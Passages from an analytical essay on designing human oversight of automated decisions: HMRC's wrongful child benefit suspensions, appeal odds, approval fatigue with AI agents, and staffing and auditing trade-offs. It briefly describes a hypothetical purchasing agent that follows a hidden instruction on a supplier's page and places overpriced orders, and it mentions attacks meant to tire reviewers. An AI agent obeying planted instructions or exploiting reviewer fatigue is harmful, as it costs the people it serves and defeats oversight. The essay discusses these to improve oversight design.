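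Many of these people had come home, but the records did not show it. Some lived in Northern Ireland and had flown back through the Republic of Ireland. In its pilot, HMRC had checked early on whether the parent was being paid through a British payroll, but it removed this check from the early stages when it expanded the scheme, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). By the end of December, HMRC had resumed 17,048 of the payments. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce child benefit fraud* reports that HMRC had confirmed 59% of the suspended claims as eligible by April 2026.

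An official who looked only at the travel records would have approved most of these suspensions, because the records themselves were wrong. The payroll check would have prevented many of the suspensions without a human decision in each case. After the suspensions, claimants did contact HMRC, which handled more than 22,500 calls, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). But HMRC put the return on the scheme at 14 to 1, so an organisation that looked only at savings might have had little reason to stop. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long, on average, people had waited for their money.

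The case for review is stronger when many people are affected by the same error, even if few of them appeal. If each affected person has an 8% chance of appealing and winning, as in the example, the chance that at least one of 50 people with the same problem succeeds is about 98%. After a single successful appeal, the organisation can correct all 50 decisions if it looks for similar cases. This calculation assumes that people appeal independently. If none of them can see what went wrong, the chance that any of them succeeds may be close to zero.

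### Agents that take many small actions

AI agents also raise *N* by splitting one job into many actions. An employee who used to approve 100 decisions a day might have to approve 5,000 if an agent takes 50 steps for each, which leaves her less than six seconds per step. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes the result as approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to the agent's requests but keep approving them. An attacker could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries.

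Review on request also works poorly for small actions. If an agent wrongly deducts €2 from each of 50 trips, Ines loses €100, but no single deduction is worth an appeal. She would need a way to contest all 50 at once, and the platform would need to show her that they are related.

A mistake can also spread before anyone looks. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that reads a hidden instruction on a supplier's web page to ignore a rival, then places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. In their cost model, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed depends on how the expected harm from one action compares with the cost of reviewing it, and on how quickly errors spread. At the rate of spread they assume, an organisation should leave about 78% of actions unreviewed if the expected harm is roughly a third of the review cost, 8% if it is four fifths, and none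 if it is higher. They invented the parameters. An organisation that applied the model would probably count only its own losses, but the law could make it pay for Ines's as well.

### Who could take the decisions back

An organisation may have to switch its software off. Deciding a million cases by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take about 208 full-time employees. The platform in the example would have 52 if it required prior human decisions and six if it relied on review. Requiring prior decisions is more expensive, but it would leave the platform with more people to take over from the software, provided that they still know how to decide a case without it.

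People who oversee an automated system may lose the abilities that the job requires. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this happens because they get less practice in gathering evidence and weighing alternatives. The field evidence is thin. The best-known study, by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025, followed experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies. Before their clinics introduced AI assistance, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations done without AI. Afterward, they did so in 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives critics' reasons for doubting that the doctors lost skill: there were only 19 of them, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and other measures of performance did not fall significantly.

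Waiting for proof would still be unwise, since the loss may not show while the software works. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) warns of systems that perform well while the people who could step in during a failure lose the ability to do so. Its study participants became more alert when they could see colleagues' reasons for overriding the AI. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) suggest keeping some decisions for humans. If the platform decided 1% of its million cases by hand, it would need two more employees, and it could compare their decisions with the software's.

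### Mixed designs at equal cost

A fair comparison gives each design the same number of staff hours. Suppose the platform has 20,000 hours for its million decisions. Of those decisions, 50,000 are severe, such as suspensions, and 950,000 are minor, such as refusing to pay for one trip. As before, 5% of each kind are wrong.

The platform could spend all its hours on prior decisions, at 1.2 minutes each. It could spend them all on review, if it made appealing easy enough that twice as many people did it. Or it could have a person spend ten minutes deciding on each severe act, keep appeals open to everybody at the original rates, and use the remaining hours for about 2,000 random checks. The table uses the formula above for the catch rate and keeps wrongful overrides at 1%. The random checks are assumed to use fresh evidence and find every error in the sample.

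| Design | Wrong severe decisions corrected, of 2,500 | Wrong minor decisions corrected, of 47,500 | Right decisions overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior decision for everything | 280 | 5,380 | 9,500 |
| Review on request for everything | 400 | 7,600 | 0 (assumed) |
| Prior decision for severe acts, review and random checks for all | 1,070 | 3,890 | 475 |

Review alone corrects the most errors, but the mixed design corrects more than twice as many severe ones and stops most of those before they take effect. The mixed design is better if a wrong severe decision does more than about six times as much harm as a wrong minor one. A lost account costs Ines €1,500 and a lost trip perhaps €10, so the mixed design is clearly better for her platform. Review alone may be better for a shop that turns down store card applications and refund requests.

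The random checks correct only about 90 errors directly. Their main use is to let the platform estimate its error rate, at about 5%, give or take one percentage point, which neither of the other designs would do. They would also almost certainly find several cases of any fault that affected 5,000 people. But sampling does not improve decisions by itself. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which sent a random 5% to 10% of draft decisions for quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back.

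Another way to save hours is to check the decisions where the software's confidence is lowest. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that sends every decision below a confidence threshold to a person and spot-checks the rest at random. If the spot-check rate is 2%, each error found that way counts as 50, since about 49 others have probably escaped. The threshold rises when too many errors are escaping and falls when the checks are stricter than necessary. The spot checks are essential for people like Ines, whose case the software gets wrong with high confidence.

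Gibbs and colleagues prove that, given enough errors, this method keeps the share that nobody audits close to a chosen level, without assumptions about how the errors arise. But they assume that the auditor always spots an error. If the platform lets 20% of errors go unaudited and its employees catch only 30% of the rest, it corrects 24% of errors, not 80%. The method also changes the threshold only when an auditor reports an error, so it would not respond to errors that employees miss.

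No mixture of this kind would fit within the same 20,000 hours after a tenfold increase, since ten minutes for each severe act would alone take 83,300 hours. Naito calculates that if review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff postpones the overload by 2.6 years. Slowing the growth postpones it for much longer, and Naito proposes to do this by limiting what people submit for review. Limiting appeals would be unjust, because it would shut out wronged people when errors are most common.

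A platform can instead limit how many decisions it makes. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, the number of approvals per hour and how many planted errors reviewers catch. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause its less important work or add reviewers. On Ines's platform, this limit would stop the software from suspending more couriers until reviewers had caught up with the existing suspensions.
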